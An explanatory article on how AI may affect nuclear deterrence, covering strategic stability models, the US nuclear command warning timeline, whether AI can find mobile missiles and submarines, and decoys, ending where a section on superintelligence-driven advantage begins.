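# Artificial intelligence, nuclear deterrence and the regulation of military AI

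## Deterrence, strategic stability and nuclear command

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by ensuring that any attacker would suffer unacceptable damage in retaliation. For it to work, enough of a country's weapons and command system must survive an initial attack, and its leaders must have the time and information to tell a real attack from a false alarm. Artificial intelligence (AI) can affect both conditions because armed forces can use it to search for hidden weapons, interpret warning data, advise leaders and speed up the fighting around a nuclear force. Most AI laws deal with civilian uses, so the regulation of military AI has become a separate subject.

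### Deterrence and the second strike

In 1946 Bernard Brodie, an early American nuclear strategist, remarked that military establishments had existed to win wars, but that their chief purpose would now be to avert them (quoted in an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point). A state can try to avert war by threatening punishment ("if you attack, I will hurt you") or denial ("if you attack, you will fail"), as Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) explain in *Delegating Destruction*. Nuclear deterrence works mainly by punishment, since no state can count on stopping a large missile attack.

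Deterrence by punishment requires a second-strike capability, which is the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. States protect this capability by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks or burying them in hardened silos. Counterforce attacks aim to remove it by targeting an opponent's nuclear forces and their command rather than its cities. Second-strike capability is a matter of degree. A state that would lose 190 of its 200 missiles would still have ten, but whether ten are enough to deter an attack depends on how much damage the attacker would accept and whether it trusts its own estimate of what it can destroy, neither of which the defender can determine from its own inventory.

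When both sides have a secure second strike, a threat to use nuclear weapons first over anything less than national survival is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction. Schwartz and Horowitz cite the political scientists Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, who found little evidence that nuclear weapons help a state to do more than defend itself. In the best-known reply, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) argued in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960, that a state need not threaten to choose nuclear war. It can act in ways that make war more likely through accident, false alarm or panic, and leave the opponent to judge whether the dispute is worth that risk. He thought the risk of such an unintended war rises in any crisis, because forces go on alert and each side has more reason to react quickly. He added that getting through one crisis proves little,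 just as surviving one round of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe. On this view, some danger of accidental war helps deter an opponent, and a government in a dispute may not want to remove all of it.

### Strategic stability

Schwartz and Horowitz define strategic stability in two ways. In the narrow sense, it means that no nuclear state has an incentive to attempt a disarming first strike. In the broad sense, it means the absence of war between nuclear states.

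The fighting between India and Pakistan in May 2025 shows that the two definitions can give different answers about the same conflict. Two nuclear states fought, so stability in the broad sense failed, but neither tried to disarm the other with nuclear weapons, which suggests that stability in the narrow sense held. However, conventional bombs can also destroy nuclear missiles, and SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), a summary of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook, reports that India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear-related roles, though both governments also took steps to avoid escalation. The narrow sense is still more useful for judging a technology, because one can ask whether the technology changes the incentive to strike, whereas wars have many causes.

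Analysts distinguish two kinds of strategic stability in the narrow sense. Crisis stability means that neither side has a reason to strike first during a confrontation, and arms-race stability means that neither side sees a need to enlarge or change its forces quickly.

Crisis stability can fail even when neither side is building more weapons. Schelling used a cap on missile numbers to show that thinking about surprise attack can reverse the conclusion of ordinary disarmament reasoning. Suppose two states accept a cap of 20 missiles each, inspectors confirm it, and neither wants more. Suppose also that retaliation needs ten surviving missiles and that each attacking missile has an 80% chance of destroying one on the ground. An attacker that fires all 20 leaves its victim with four on average, too few to retaliate, so each side has a reason to strike first. With a cap of 200, an attacker that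 fires all its missiles leaves 40 on average, enough to retaliate. At least on these assumptions, larger arsenals are safer in a crisis.

The opposite failure is just as easy to imagine. Two states each keep submarines that the other cannot find, so neither gains by firing first in a crisis. One then builds missile defences, the other adds warheads to be sure of getting through, and the first responds with more interceptors. Both spend heavily and trust each other less, while the submarines remain as safe as before.

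### The reciprocal fear of surprise attack

A state that doesn't want war may still strike first because it fears that the other side is about to. Schelling illustrates this with an armed householder who meets an armed burglar. Neither wants to shoot, but each may do so because he thinks the other might.

A simple model similar to Schelling's shows when such fear gives a state reason to strike first. Let L1 be the state's loss in a war in which it strikes first, L2 its loss in a war in which the opponent does, and q the probability it assigns to the opponent striking. If the state strikes, it loses L1. If it waits, it loses L2 if the opponent strikes and nothing otherwise, so its expected loss is q × L2. Striking first looks better when q × L2 > L1, or q > L1/L2.

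Suppose L2 is 100, and L1 is 90 because most of the opponent's weapons would survive a first strike and could be used to retaliate. The threshold is then 0.9, so pre-empting makes sense only if leaders are at least 90% sure that an attack is coming. If better counterforce cuts L1 to 30, the threshold falls to 0.3. Leaders who put the chance of an attack at 40% would now have reason to strike first, even though the opponent's intentions haven't changed. The opponent can make the same calculation, which gives it more reason to fear a first strike.

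*The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack* (Schelling, 1958), later a chapter of Schelling's book, asked whether such fears feed on each other, with one side attacking because it thinks the other may attack out of the same fear. In the book's model, each side values peace at 1, a simultaneous attack at 0, a successful surprise attack at h, and being the victim of one at −h. Each side also has a known probability, P, of attacking when it should not, whether through irrationality, misjudgement or accident. Peace holds if P is below 1 − h for both sides. If h is 0.5, P must therefore be below 0.5. When P is 0.2 for both, mutual restraint is worth 0.64 to each side and attacking a restrained opponent only 0.4, so neither chooses war. When P is 0.8 for both, restraint is worth 0.04 and attack 0.1, so both attack and each ends with 0.

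Schelling found that the fears do not compound between two calculating players who know these probabilities. If the basic probabilities are enough to make one side attack, both attack. If they are not, the risk of war remains what it was from accident and irrationality alone. The fears spiral only when he assumes that the players are nervous rather than calculating, so that each becomes more likely to shoot as its fear of the other grows. A military command that raises its alert level step by step as its opponent does the same seems more like the nervous player than the calculating one.

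Schelling also found that a state can gain by limiting its own ability to launch a surprise attack. If the opponent's risk of irrational attack is high and beyond anyone's control, that ability gives the state a motive to strike, the opponent knows it, and both are worse off. The state could even benefit from improving the opponent's alert system. He compared this to two distrustful partners who need separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one cannot afford a padlock, the other should buy it for him.

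The L1/L2 threshold takes q as given, though q depends on what the opponent believes. It also treats L1 as known, though L1 depends on how many weapons would survive a strike that nobody has ever tried, and doubt on that point is a strong reason for caution. It leaves out the options of going on alert or negotiating, as well as moral and political revulsion against nuclear use. It also assumes that waiting brings no loss if no attack comes. If waiting would still bring a loss of 10 in that case, because the state is losing a conventional war, say, the threshold becomes (30 − 10)/(100 − 10), or about 0.22 instead of 0.3. The model can help show whether a new capability strengthens or weakens the incentive to strike first, but it is a poor guide to how likely war is.

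### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, procedures and people through which leaders receive warning, make decisions and send orders. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes the rule that governs the American system as "always/never". The forces must always be able to carry out a President's order, and must never launch or detonate a weapon by accident or without such an order. These requirements are in tension because a safeguard against unauthorised use can also block authorised use.

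By some estimates the system has about 250 separate parts, and nobody designed it as a whole. The United States and Canada finished a line of 57 Arctic radar stations in 1957 to detect Soviet bombers. By the same year the Soviet Union had an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which those radars could not detect. New radars followed in 1961 and warning satellites in the 1970s.

Today the warning sequence begins when satellites detect the infrared signal of a missile's engines, within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Greenland and Britain then track the missile through the middle of its flight. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that the assessment of whether an attack is under way draws on two independent sources that use different physical principles, such as infrared and radar, so that a fault in one should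 not affect the other. Confirmation by radar takes time because the missile must first climb into the radar's view.

If the warning appears credible, officers brief the President, who confers with the Secretary of Defense and senior commanders. Strategic Command, which is responsible for nuclear forces, supplies the options, but only the President can authorise a launch. Command posts then send the order to missile crews, bombers and submarines as an Emergency Action Message, which can travel by land line, satellite or aircraft. The E-4B, a modified Boeing 747, serves as a flying command centre if the ground posts are destroyed. The E-6B, a modified Boeing 707, relays orders to submarines and can control the launch of land-based missiles.

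All of this has to happen while the missile is in flight if the order is to go out before the warheads land. Cortino and Murphy put an ICBM's flight time at less than thirty minutes. A submarine can fire from much closer, and public estimates of its missile's flight time are commonly about fifteen minutes or less. The table uses those two flight times. Its durations for the steps are round figures assumed for illustration, not taken from an official timetable.

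| Point in the sequence | Minutes left, ICBM | Minutes left, submarine missile |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 30 | 15 |
| After satellite detection and radar confirmation (5 minutes) | 25 | 10 |
| After assessment and reaching the President (3 minutes) | 22 | 7 |
| Last moment for an order that takes 7 minutes to send and carry out | 7 | 7 |
| Time for briefing and decision | 15 | 0 |

Radars might detect a nearer missile sooner, so the real gap could be somewhat smaller. But the steps before and after the decision do not shrink in proportion to the flight time, so a shorter flight mainly cuts the time people have to think. Hypersonic glide weapons, which manoeuvre and are harder to track, add to this time pressure.

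### Launch on warning

The deadline in the table applies only to leaders who want to fire before they are hit. Launch on warning means launching nuclear weapons when sensors report an attack, before any warhead has landed. States may want this option because an opponent knows where their silos are and could destroy the missiles still inside. The deadline does not apply to submarines at sea. A state that trusts its submarines, and trusts that an order will reach them after an attack, can wait for the explosions and still retaliate.

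In the model, launch on warning has two opposite effects. It raises L1 for an attacker, because its warheads would hit empty silos, and so makes a deliberate first strike less attractive. It also raises P, the chance of an attack that nobody should have ordered, because a false report can start a war. Warning systems gave false alarms more than once during the Cold War. Which effect is larger depends on how reliable the warning is and how much time people have to question it.

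Only weapons that are ready to fire can be launched on warning. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate that 2,100 to 2,200 warheads are on ballistic missiles at high alert, nearly all of them Russian or American and a smaller number French or British.

### Three kinds of software

Computers have been part of this sequence since the 1950s, so "AI in nuclear command" can refer to at least three kinds of software. These need to be considered separately because they fail in different ways.

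Fixed-rule software follows instructions that people wrote in advance and always gives the same output for the same input. Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, report that missile warning relies on such software to identify a launch and its trajectory, and that human operators then validate the result. The Soviet Union's partly automatic retaliation system, Perimeter, also ran on fixed rules. Planners have preferred such systems because engineers can inspect the rules and predict the result. Their weakness is that they apply the rules even in situations the programmers did not foresee.

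To apply machine learning to sensor data, engineers give a program many examples, and it adjusts itself until it can sort new ones, such as satellite images that do or do not contain a mobile missile launcher. Deep learning, the form behind most recent progress, passes the data through many layers of simple calculations and can pick up patterns that nobody could write down as a rule. Mishra and Reiner describe an American system called Pathfinder that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture for the officers who watch North American airspace. It is hard to see how such programs reach their results, and they depend on the examples they learned from. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that there is very little real data on nuclear war from which a program could learn. An error rate measured on peacetime data may therefore be a poor guide to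 how well the program would work in a nuclear war.

A large language model is an AI system trained on text that can answer questions, summarise and recommend actions. It could summarise diplomatic messages and intelligence reports for a leader's staff, or draft a list of options. Its output is prose, which is easy to use but hard to check. Unlike a radar classifier, which can be wrong about a track, a language model can be wrong about what an opponent intends and give plausible, well-written reasons for its answer. The answer may also change when someone words the question differently.

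The boundaries between the three kinds are less clear in practice. Mishra and Reiner call expert systems, which imitate a specialist's judgement, deterministic, but also write that these systems improve with experience. A single decision-support system, software that sorts information or proposes options for a human decision-maker, can contain all three.

It is uncertain how widely nuclear commands already use newer AI software, because all nine nuclear states keep the subject secret. Kristensen and Korda write that AI now contributes to many NC3 systems, and that its main role is assumed to be support work such as predicting maintenance needs, training simulators and routine monitoring. Modernisation gives the United States an opportunity to add more. The Congressional Budget Office estimates that the country will spend $154 billion on sustaining and modernising NC3 from 2025 through 2034,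 and Strategic Command says that it will use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making" while keeping a human in the loop.

### Arsenals and treaties in 2026

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel. Kristensen and Korda estimate that they had 12,187 warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles, including 4,012 deployed with missiles and aircraft. Russia and the United States hold around 83% of the stockpiled weapons. The total is still falling only because those two countries are dismantling retired warheads, and the pace is slowing each year.

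China's nuclear arsenal is growing faster than any other country's. It grew from about 600 warheads to about 620 during 2025. The number of launchers is growing faster still, and China now has more ICBM launchers than either Russia or the United States. Kristensen and Korda think most Chinese warheads remain in storage, with perhaps up to 34 deployed. In their view, putting warheads on missiles and pairing them with an early-warning system now in development would strengthen China's second strike. That should make a first strike against China less tempting. But the build-up has also given American advocates of a larger arsenal an argument for deploying more warheads, which SIPRI describes as a reaction to China's deployments. The same build-up can therefore help crisis stability and harm arms-race stability. According to SIPRI, even with more than 1,000 warheads in 2030, China would have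 only about a quarter of the current stockpile of either Russia or the United States.

Treaty limits no longer restrain the two largest arsenals. New START, signed in 2010, held the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed delivery vehicles each, with inspections and data exchanges. It expired on 5 February 2026 without a replacement. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. *Садитесь, тройка!*, an October 2026 article in the Russian daily Kommersant, describes a situation without treaties, tacit understandings or talks on new limits, for the first time since the 1970s. If the handshake deal existed, there was no visible sign of it by then. A few older agreements survive, such as the 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of accidental nuclear war, but they do not limit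 the number of weapons. Outsiders have also lost the official figures on deployed forces that the treaty produced, and a government that must estimate the other side's numbers has a reason to estimate high.

Efforts to reach a successor agreement are held up partly by disagreement over who must sign. Russia offered to keep the old limits for a time, but Washington was not interested because it did not want to cap its own forces while China's grew. It wants China in any new agreement, while Russia wants the British and French arsenals taken into account, the Kremlin's spokesman said in October, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*. On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin held their countries' first three-way summit, in Shenzhen. They agreed to pursue a dialogue on nuclear risks, according to China's Foreign Ministry, as reported in EconoTimes'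 *Trump, Putin and Xi Commit to Nuclear-Risk Dialogue in Shenzhen* (2026). They announced no limits on weapons and, according to EconoTimes' *Trump’s Asia Summit Yields Broad Pledges but No Arms-Control Deal* (2026), no specific steps for carrying out their declarations.

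## Whether AI can find hidden missiles and submarines

For most nuclear states, the weapons most likely to survive a first strike are the ones an attacker cannot find. One argument holds that AI threatens retaliatory forces because they depend on staying hidden, and AI will help armed forces find them by analyzing more sensor data in less time. A first strike would then destroy more of these weapons, which would lower the threshold for striking first. Each step of this argument could fail. Some forces don't rely on hiding, slow analysis may not be what protects the others, and an attacker that finds a weapon may still fail to destroy it.

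The best-known version of the argument is in *The New Era of Counterforce*, by the political scientists Lieber and Press (2017). They argue in a shorter Belfer Center policy brief, *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, that hardened silos have lost much of their value. They estimate that a warhead from an American submarine had about a 9% chance of destroying a hardened silo in 1985 and about a 90% chance by 2017. At the 2017 rate, if an attacker aimed one warhead at each of 200 silos, about 20 missiles would survive. With two warheads per silo, about two would survive, assuming that misses are independent.

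Concealment therefore matters more than it used to. *The Hunt for Mobile Missiles* (Bracken 2020) reports that nearly every nuclear state except the United States has come to prefer mobile missiles since the 1990s. The United States relies on submarines and keeps a larger share of its warheads on them than Russia or China does (Stefanick 2025, *Undersea nuclear forces*). China is a partial exception because many of its new missiles go into silos. *Is the Hunt Back On?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, concludes that this makes China's forces more vulnerable in the near term than their number suggests. The danger to silos comes from accurate warheads, since an attacker already knows where the silos are.

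### Road-mobile missiles

A road-mobile missile travels on a heavy truck that also raises and fires it. The truck's base is easier to find than the truck itself. CSIS analysts used satellite images to confirm an undeclared North Korean missile base at Sinpung-dong, about 27 kilometres from the Chinese border, and estimated that it houses six to nine launchers for intercontinental missiles. But North Korean missile bases almost always keep their launchers underground, as CSIS notes elsewhere, so an image of a base does not show whether a launcher is inside.

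Once a launcher leaves its base, a searcher needs frequent images to track it. Cameras fail at night and under cloud. Radar satellites avoid both problems by sending out radio pulses and building an image from the echoes, but tunnels and bridges still block the view, and a metal object of the right shape can produce an echo like a launcher's. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes, but the Earth turns beneath it, so the revisit time (the wait before it can image the same road again) may be many hours. More satellites shorten the wait. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), a paper on autonomy and nuclear weapons, describes a case for effective tracking that assumes satellite passes every 24 minutes, supplemented by drones and other aircraft. The paper does not treat this coverage as a demonstrated capability. In 24 minutes a launcher moving at 40 kilometres an hour can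 cover 16 kilometres, which leaves a circle of about 800 square kilometres to search.

Analysts could not look through all these images by eye. Automatic recognition software can pick out objects that resemble launchers, but its main difficulty is that launchers are rare. As an invented example, suppose that 100 launchers share a country's roads with 99,900 other heavy vehicles, and that the software recognises 95% of the launchers but mistakes 1% of the other vehicles for launchers. It will flag 95 launchers and 999 other vehicles, so only about 9% of its alerts will be correct. Now suppose that a different kind of sensor, with the same error rates and independent errors, must confirm each alert before anyone acts on it. The confirmed alerts will include about 90 launchers and 10 other vehicles, so about 90% will be correct, but the attacker will miss ten launchers instead of five.

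This is why Bracken expects progress to come from combining sensors rather than from a satellite that can detect everything. He contrasts the occasional satellite passes of the Cold War with "high touch" reconnaissance, in which drones, phone tracking, security cameras, hacked computers and informers make repeated contact with the same target. AI would direct the sensors, find the target in their data and pass its location to a weapon. In the late 1980s an American research project called the Survivable Adaptive Planning Experiment tried to use expert systems to turn reconnaissance of Soviet mobile missiles into targeting plans for B-2 bombers, but the technology was not good enough. Image recognition has improved so much since then that AI probably does remove an important obstacle on land, at least where the sensors can collect the data.

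Even if AI recognised a mobile launcher perfectly, an attacker would still have to hit it before it moved. Three minutes after being spotted, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be up to 2 kilometres away. After ten minutes it could be up to 6.7 kilometres away, and after thirty, up to 20. The area it could be in grows with the square of the time, from about 13 square kilometres to 140 and then 1,260, although roads and terrain rule out much of it.

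Geist and Lohn (2018), two researchers at the American policy research organisation RAND, modelled this delay in *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* They reported that an attacker who knew a launcher's position when it fired would still need three 475-kiloton warheads with a ten-minute flight to be confident of destroying it, or five 100-kiloton warheads. One or two nuclear cruise missiles launched from nearby could do it. With a flight of only a few minutes, even conventional weapons might be enough. The study predates most of the recent progress in AI, but better software does not shorten a missile's flight. It could help a weapon correct its course in flight, though Geist and Lohn thought this would require extremely sophisticated guidance. Without such guidance, the attacker must place weapons close to the launchers and strike during the few minutes when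 they are vulnerable. That is easier against North Korea than against the interior of Russia or China.

Earlier work on China was similarly mixed. In *Tracking Chinese Strategic Mobile Missiles*, Li (2007) doubted that a proposed American system of radar satellites could keep track of China's DF-31 missiles if their crews took fairly simple countermeasures. But he also thought the missiles' survival was not guaranteed, because the American arsenal was so large. An attacker with enough warheads can partly compensate for not knowing exactly where missiles are by attacking whole areas.

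Recent wars give some support to the view that missiles and bombers have become easier to find and destroy. In the 1991 Gulf War, the American-led coalition struggled greatly to find Iraq's mobile missiles. In Operation Rising Lion, however, Israel combined intelligence, covert operations and conventional forces to reduce significantly Iran's ability to retaliate with ballistic missiles, according to CSIS, which also cites Ukraine's attacks on Russian strategic bombers. Neither case comes close to a disarming nuclear strike. Destroying launchers over several days is a major achievement in a conventional war, but in a nuclear war the missiles fired in the meantime could destroy cities.

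Mobility also protects launchers only once they have left their bases. Bracken writes that no country has ever fully dispersed its mobile missiles, and that doing so in a crisis could provoke the attack it was meant to survive. Sending the launchers out may look like preparation to fire.

### Submarines

A ballistic missile submarine in port or on the surface is visible from space, and Stefanick assumes that an opponent can detect it there. Once it dives, seawater blocks radio waves and absorbs light within a short distance. Sound travels much farther, so navies search mainly by sound.

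Passive sonar listens for the noise of a submarine's machinery and propeller. It does not reveal the listener, but its range is limited and a single sensor gives only the target's direction. Active sonar sends out a pulse and listens for the echo. It works against quiet submarines, but the pulse reveals the sender, and hull coatings can absorb part of the pulse. According to *Passive Sonar Sensor Placement for Undersea Surveillance* (2025), passive sensors usually make the initial detection, and active sonar then locates and tracks the target.

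The standard passive sonar equation, in decibels, shows where AI can help:

signal excess = source level − transmission loss − noise level + array gain − detection threshold

The source level is the noise the submarine makes, and transmission loss is how much that sound weakens on its way to the sensor. The noise level is the background sound from waves, ships and animals. Array gain is the benefit of combining many underwater microphones, and the detection threshold is how far the signal must stand out before the operator can call it a submarine. Detection becomes likely when the signal excess is above zero. AI can lower the threshold by recognising faint patterns and can help combine the microphones, but it cannot increase the submarine's noise or reduce the background noise.

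If sound spreads equally in all directions, transmission loss rises by 6 decibels each time the distance doubles. An algorithm that can detect sounds 6 decibels fainter would therefore double the detection range. Making the submarine 20 decibels quieter would cut the range to a tenth of the original, and the same algorithm would only bring it back to a fifth. Real oceans, however, bend and channel sound in ways that depend on temperature. *Climate Change and Military Power* (2024) examines how warming changes the way sound travels underwater. Software trained on old recordings might become less reliable as the water changes.

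Stefanick argues that signal processing generally cannot make up for quieter submarines and a noisier ocean. Lowering the detection threshold produces more detections but also more false alarms. He observes that passive detection ranges seem to be shrinking despite better sonar, and that nuclear submarines are so hard for other submarines to detect that they occasionally collide.

The size of the ocean makes the searcher's task harder still. American submarines have direct access to tens of millions of square kilometres. If they use 30 million, and each sensor can detect a submarine within 10 kilometres, covering the area once would take about 95,000 sensors. Doubling the range would reduce the number to about 24,000, which is still an enormous system to install, power and connect. If each of those 24,000 sensors gave one false alarm every 1,000 hours, the network would produce about 24 an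 hour. The attacker also has to track all the submarines at once, continuously until it strikes.

Other detection methods don't rely on sound. A submarine's steel hull slightly distorts the Earth's magnetic field, but the distortion weakens with roughly the cube of the distance, so a magnetic sensor ten times as sensitive reaches only about twice as far. Satellites might detect the faint trace of a wake on the surface, though a submarine can reduce that trace by going deeper and slowing down. AI could help distinguish such traces from ordinary waves, but only where a trace exists.

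### The dispute over transparent oceans

Some analysts expect these technologies together to make the oceans "transparent". Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues (2020), in *Transparent Oceans?*, reasoned from first principles that the task of evading new detection methods "may be insuperable" for missile submarines. In the latest technical assessment, *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”*, Sanchez (2026) concluded that a threat to these submarines in the coming decades is highly unlikely. He examined quantum sensors, sensors in space, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that only applying AI to passive sonar can improve detection, and that this improvement is evolutionary rather than revolutionary. Stefanick likewise expects submarines to remain reliable second-strike forces for the next 20 years and beyond.

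Field trials have been far smaller in scale than a disarming strike would require. Professor Roberts told a UK parliamentary committee that the last such attempt layered several sensors over a relatively small area of coastal water.

Cold War history is a reason to be cautious about reassuring public assessments. Cote (2019) writes in *Invisible nuclear-armed submarines, or transparent oceans?* that the oceans hid American missile submarines but not Soviet ones. Many strategists assumed they hid both, because the difference was kept secret. Lieber and Press say that during some periods the United States trailed every Soviet missile submarine at sea. A navy that could do the same today would have good reason to keep it secret. But the Soviet submarines were easier to hear, so their detection does not show that better processing can find the quietest ones. A Belfer Center summary of Sanchez's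 study limits his conclusion to fleets that are already survivable, so noisier submarines may still be at risk.

Cote emphasises that the chance of finding a submarine depends largely on whose it is, who is looking and where. Russian and Chinese submarines are easier to detect than American ones, and their ports lie close to the territory of American allies. Both navies therefore keep them near home in "bastions", areas they protect with attack submarines, ships, aircraft and mines. An American submarine hunting there would itself be at risk. The United States also has only about 50 attack submarines for all purposes, compared with 96 in the Atlantic and Pacific in 1985.

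New sensors may help the defender more than the hunter in these waters, because a country can install and maintain sensors more easily near its own coast than across an ocean. Horowitz (2026) told an American commission on China that China could build extensive underwater sensors within the First Island Chain, the line of islands off its coast, and make Western naval operations there more difficult. Such a network would help China detect American attack submarines approaching its bastions, but not American missile submarines in the open Pacific.

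On present evidence, better data analysis could plausibly reveal some hidden mobile missiles, but the case that it could reveal quiet submarines in the open ocean is weak.

### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

An attacker that wants to avoid retaliation must destroy almost all of its opponent's nuclear launchers. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and the attacker destroys each one with probability p, independently of the others. On average 100 × (1 − p) launchers survive, and the chance that none survives is p¹⁰⁰. If p is 0.9, ten survive on average and the chance of destroying them all is about 0.003%. If p is 0.99, one survives on average and the chance rises to 37%. For a 90% chance of destroying them all, p must be about 0.999.

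Even a p of 0.9 is hard to reach because the attacker must locate the launcher, keep track of it and hit it. If each task succeeds 97% of the time, p is about 0.91. For p to reach 0.99, each must succeed about 99.7% of the time. Smaller arsenals are much more vulnerable. Against ten launchers, a p of 0.9 gives a 35% chance of hitting them all, which is one reason Lieber and Press warn that cutting arsenals while sensors improve could be destabilising.

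It is unrealistic to assume that each attack succeeds or fails independently, because the same satellites, networks and software would guide them all. If the software misclassifies one well-made decoy as a launcher, it will probably misclassify the next one too. In the last two rows of the table, the average is still ten survivors, but the attacks can fail together.

| Assumption, for 100 launchers | Average survivors | Chance that none survives |
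|---|---|---|
| Independent attacks, p = 0.9 | 10 | 0.003% |
| Independent attacks, p = 0.99 | 1 | 37% |
| Shared sensors: 90% chance that they work and p is 0.99, 10% chance that they fail and p is 0.09 | 10 | 33% |
| All or nothing: 90% chance that every attack succeeds, 10% chance that every attack fails | 10 | 90% |

Two strikes can each leave an average of ten launchers intact, yet one almost certainly fails to disarm the opponent while the other probably succeeds. Shared failures make complete success far more likely than it would be if failures were independent, but they also create a real chance of disaster. In the third row, the attacker has a one in ten chance of facing about 91 surviving launchers, and it might not learn that its sensors had failed until the retaliation began.

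The defender can make a similar mistake by treating its launchers as 100 separate problems for the attacker when they share a communications network or maintenance schedule, or routinely use the same tunnels. Bracken particularly emphasizes insiders, such as a technician with a flash drive who could expose or disable many missiles at once.

Analysts disagree about how certain an attacker must be of destroying every weapon. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* suggests that even a low probability of a single weapon surviving could deter an attack. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change*, from Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies, explains that optimists of this kind think a vulnerable arsenal still has a large deterrent effect. They are probably right about a government choosing between peace and a surprise attack. But a government that already expects nuclear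 war may prefer facing ten retaliating missiles to facing a hundred.

### Decoys and deception

The side that is hiding can also use AI. When Geist and Lohn brought AI researchers and nuclear specialists together in 2017, a group dominated by nuclear specialists concluded that AI could track an opponent's retaliatory forces. A group that included an expert on generative adversarial networks disagreed. In these networks, one program learns to make fakes that another cannot tell from real examples. That group argued that most machine-learning methods can be manipulated this way and that states could use such manipulation to hide their launchers.

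A country that knows an opponent is watching can move its launchers in a misleading pattern for years, so that the opponent's software learns the wrong patterns while it is still being developed. Once the software is in use, the country can disguise real launchers or build decoys. Researchers have shown that altering an image too slightly for a person to notice can make a program misclassify it, and that an attacker can do this without access to the program. Disguising a real launcher is harder than altering an image, because the disguise must work from several angles and against radar and heat sensors as well as cameras.

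Even simple decoys can greatly increase the number of warheads an attacker needs. Geist and Lohn estimate that each mobile target requires three large warheads, so attacking 100 launchers would take 300. If the defender adds 400 decoys that the attacker cannot distinguish from launchers, the total rises to 1,500, nearly the entire deployed strategic force that New START allowed. Geist argues in his 2023 book *Deterrence under Uncertainty* that AI can improve decoys and deception as well as detection.

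It is still uncertain whether hiding can keep pace with searching. A decoy must look real to every sensor that observes it, and long surveillance may expose one that never refuels or exchanges messages. The defender also can't test its decoys against the opponent's secret software. But decoys can still work if they sometimes fail to fool the attacker, because by the arithmetic above the defender only has to keep p well below 0.99 or make the attacker doubt its estimate of p.

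### Why belief is enough

That doubt can deter an attacker but also frighten a defender. Geist and Lohn argue that AI may be destabilising because it "works just well enough to feed uncertainty". Suppose p is really 0.9 but the defender believes it is 0.99. The defender then expects one launcher to survive instead of ten. It may launch on warning, send its missiles out of their bases early in a crisis or build more. It would take these risks even though the attacker could not have disarmed it and may never have wanted to.

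The opposite error is just as dangerous. An attacker that believes p is 0.99 when it is really 0.9 thinks it has a better than one in three chance of escaping retaliation, when its true chance is about one in 38,000. The attacker can use exercises to measure how well it tracks launchers on an ordinary day, but not how well it would track them when an opponent is on alert and jamming its sensors.

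Russian policy offers some evidence that fear of such capabilities affects the choice of weapons. Geist and Lohn write that at the start of the century Moscow planned to rely on mobile missiles and scrap its large silo-based ones. It later reinvested in large silo-based missiles with Sarmat. They attribute this to anxiety about the mobile force and interpret it as a move towards launching during an attack. They see the same anxiety in Status-6, now called Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that Russian television revealed in 2015. Governments also buy weapons for other reasons, such as prestige and pressure from industry, so the link is plausible but unproven. Bracken similarly suggests that China may be building up its forces because it recognises that AI-directed searches will make its deterrent vulnerable.

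States have difficulty reassuring each other about their ability to find hidden weapons because that ability is hard to observe. Cold War satellites could count missiles, but a photograph of a data centre does not show how well its software finds launchers. Geist and Lohn note that the United States may want to track North Korean launchers, while Russia and China fear that the same technology will eventually threaten their own. Sethi (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability*, accepts that such fears could push states towards hair-trigger alerts. But she thinks the foundation of deterrence remains intact because no attacker can be certain that a first strike would prevent all retaliation. Fear of a first strike can lead a state to adopt more dangerous procedures even if such a strike remains too risky to be worthwhile.

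The proposed responses differ sharply. Lieber and Press recommend that the United States improve its counterforce weapons and avoid reducing its arsenal. They argue that restraint would gain the country little because it will build better sensors and precise weapons for conventional war anyway. They acknowledge, however, that counterforce can provoke arms races. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep weapons suited to a disarming strike beyond a certain distance from mobile launchers. Inspectors can check the location of a missile battery more easily than the quality of an algorithm, and the longer flight time would give launchers more time to move. Participants in the RAND workshops thought the danger would be greatest just after AI made a new capability possible, before either side had learned how well it worked.

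## Whether a large lead in AI could end mutual vulnerability

Better sensors alone would probably not let one nuclear state disarm another. A broader argument is that a state with a large lead in AI could improve its sensors, missiles, cyber weapons and missile defences together, faster than a rival could respond. That would end mutual vulnerability, the condition in which each side can destroy the other no matter who strikes first.

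Many versions of the argument assume very advanced AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence would be far more capable than AGI. If AI systems speed up the development of their successors, one state might reach superintelligence quickly and gain a decisive advantage.

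### What the attacker would have to do at once

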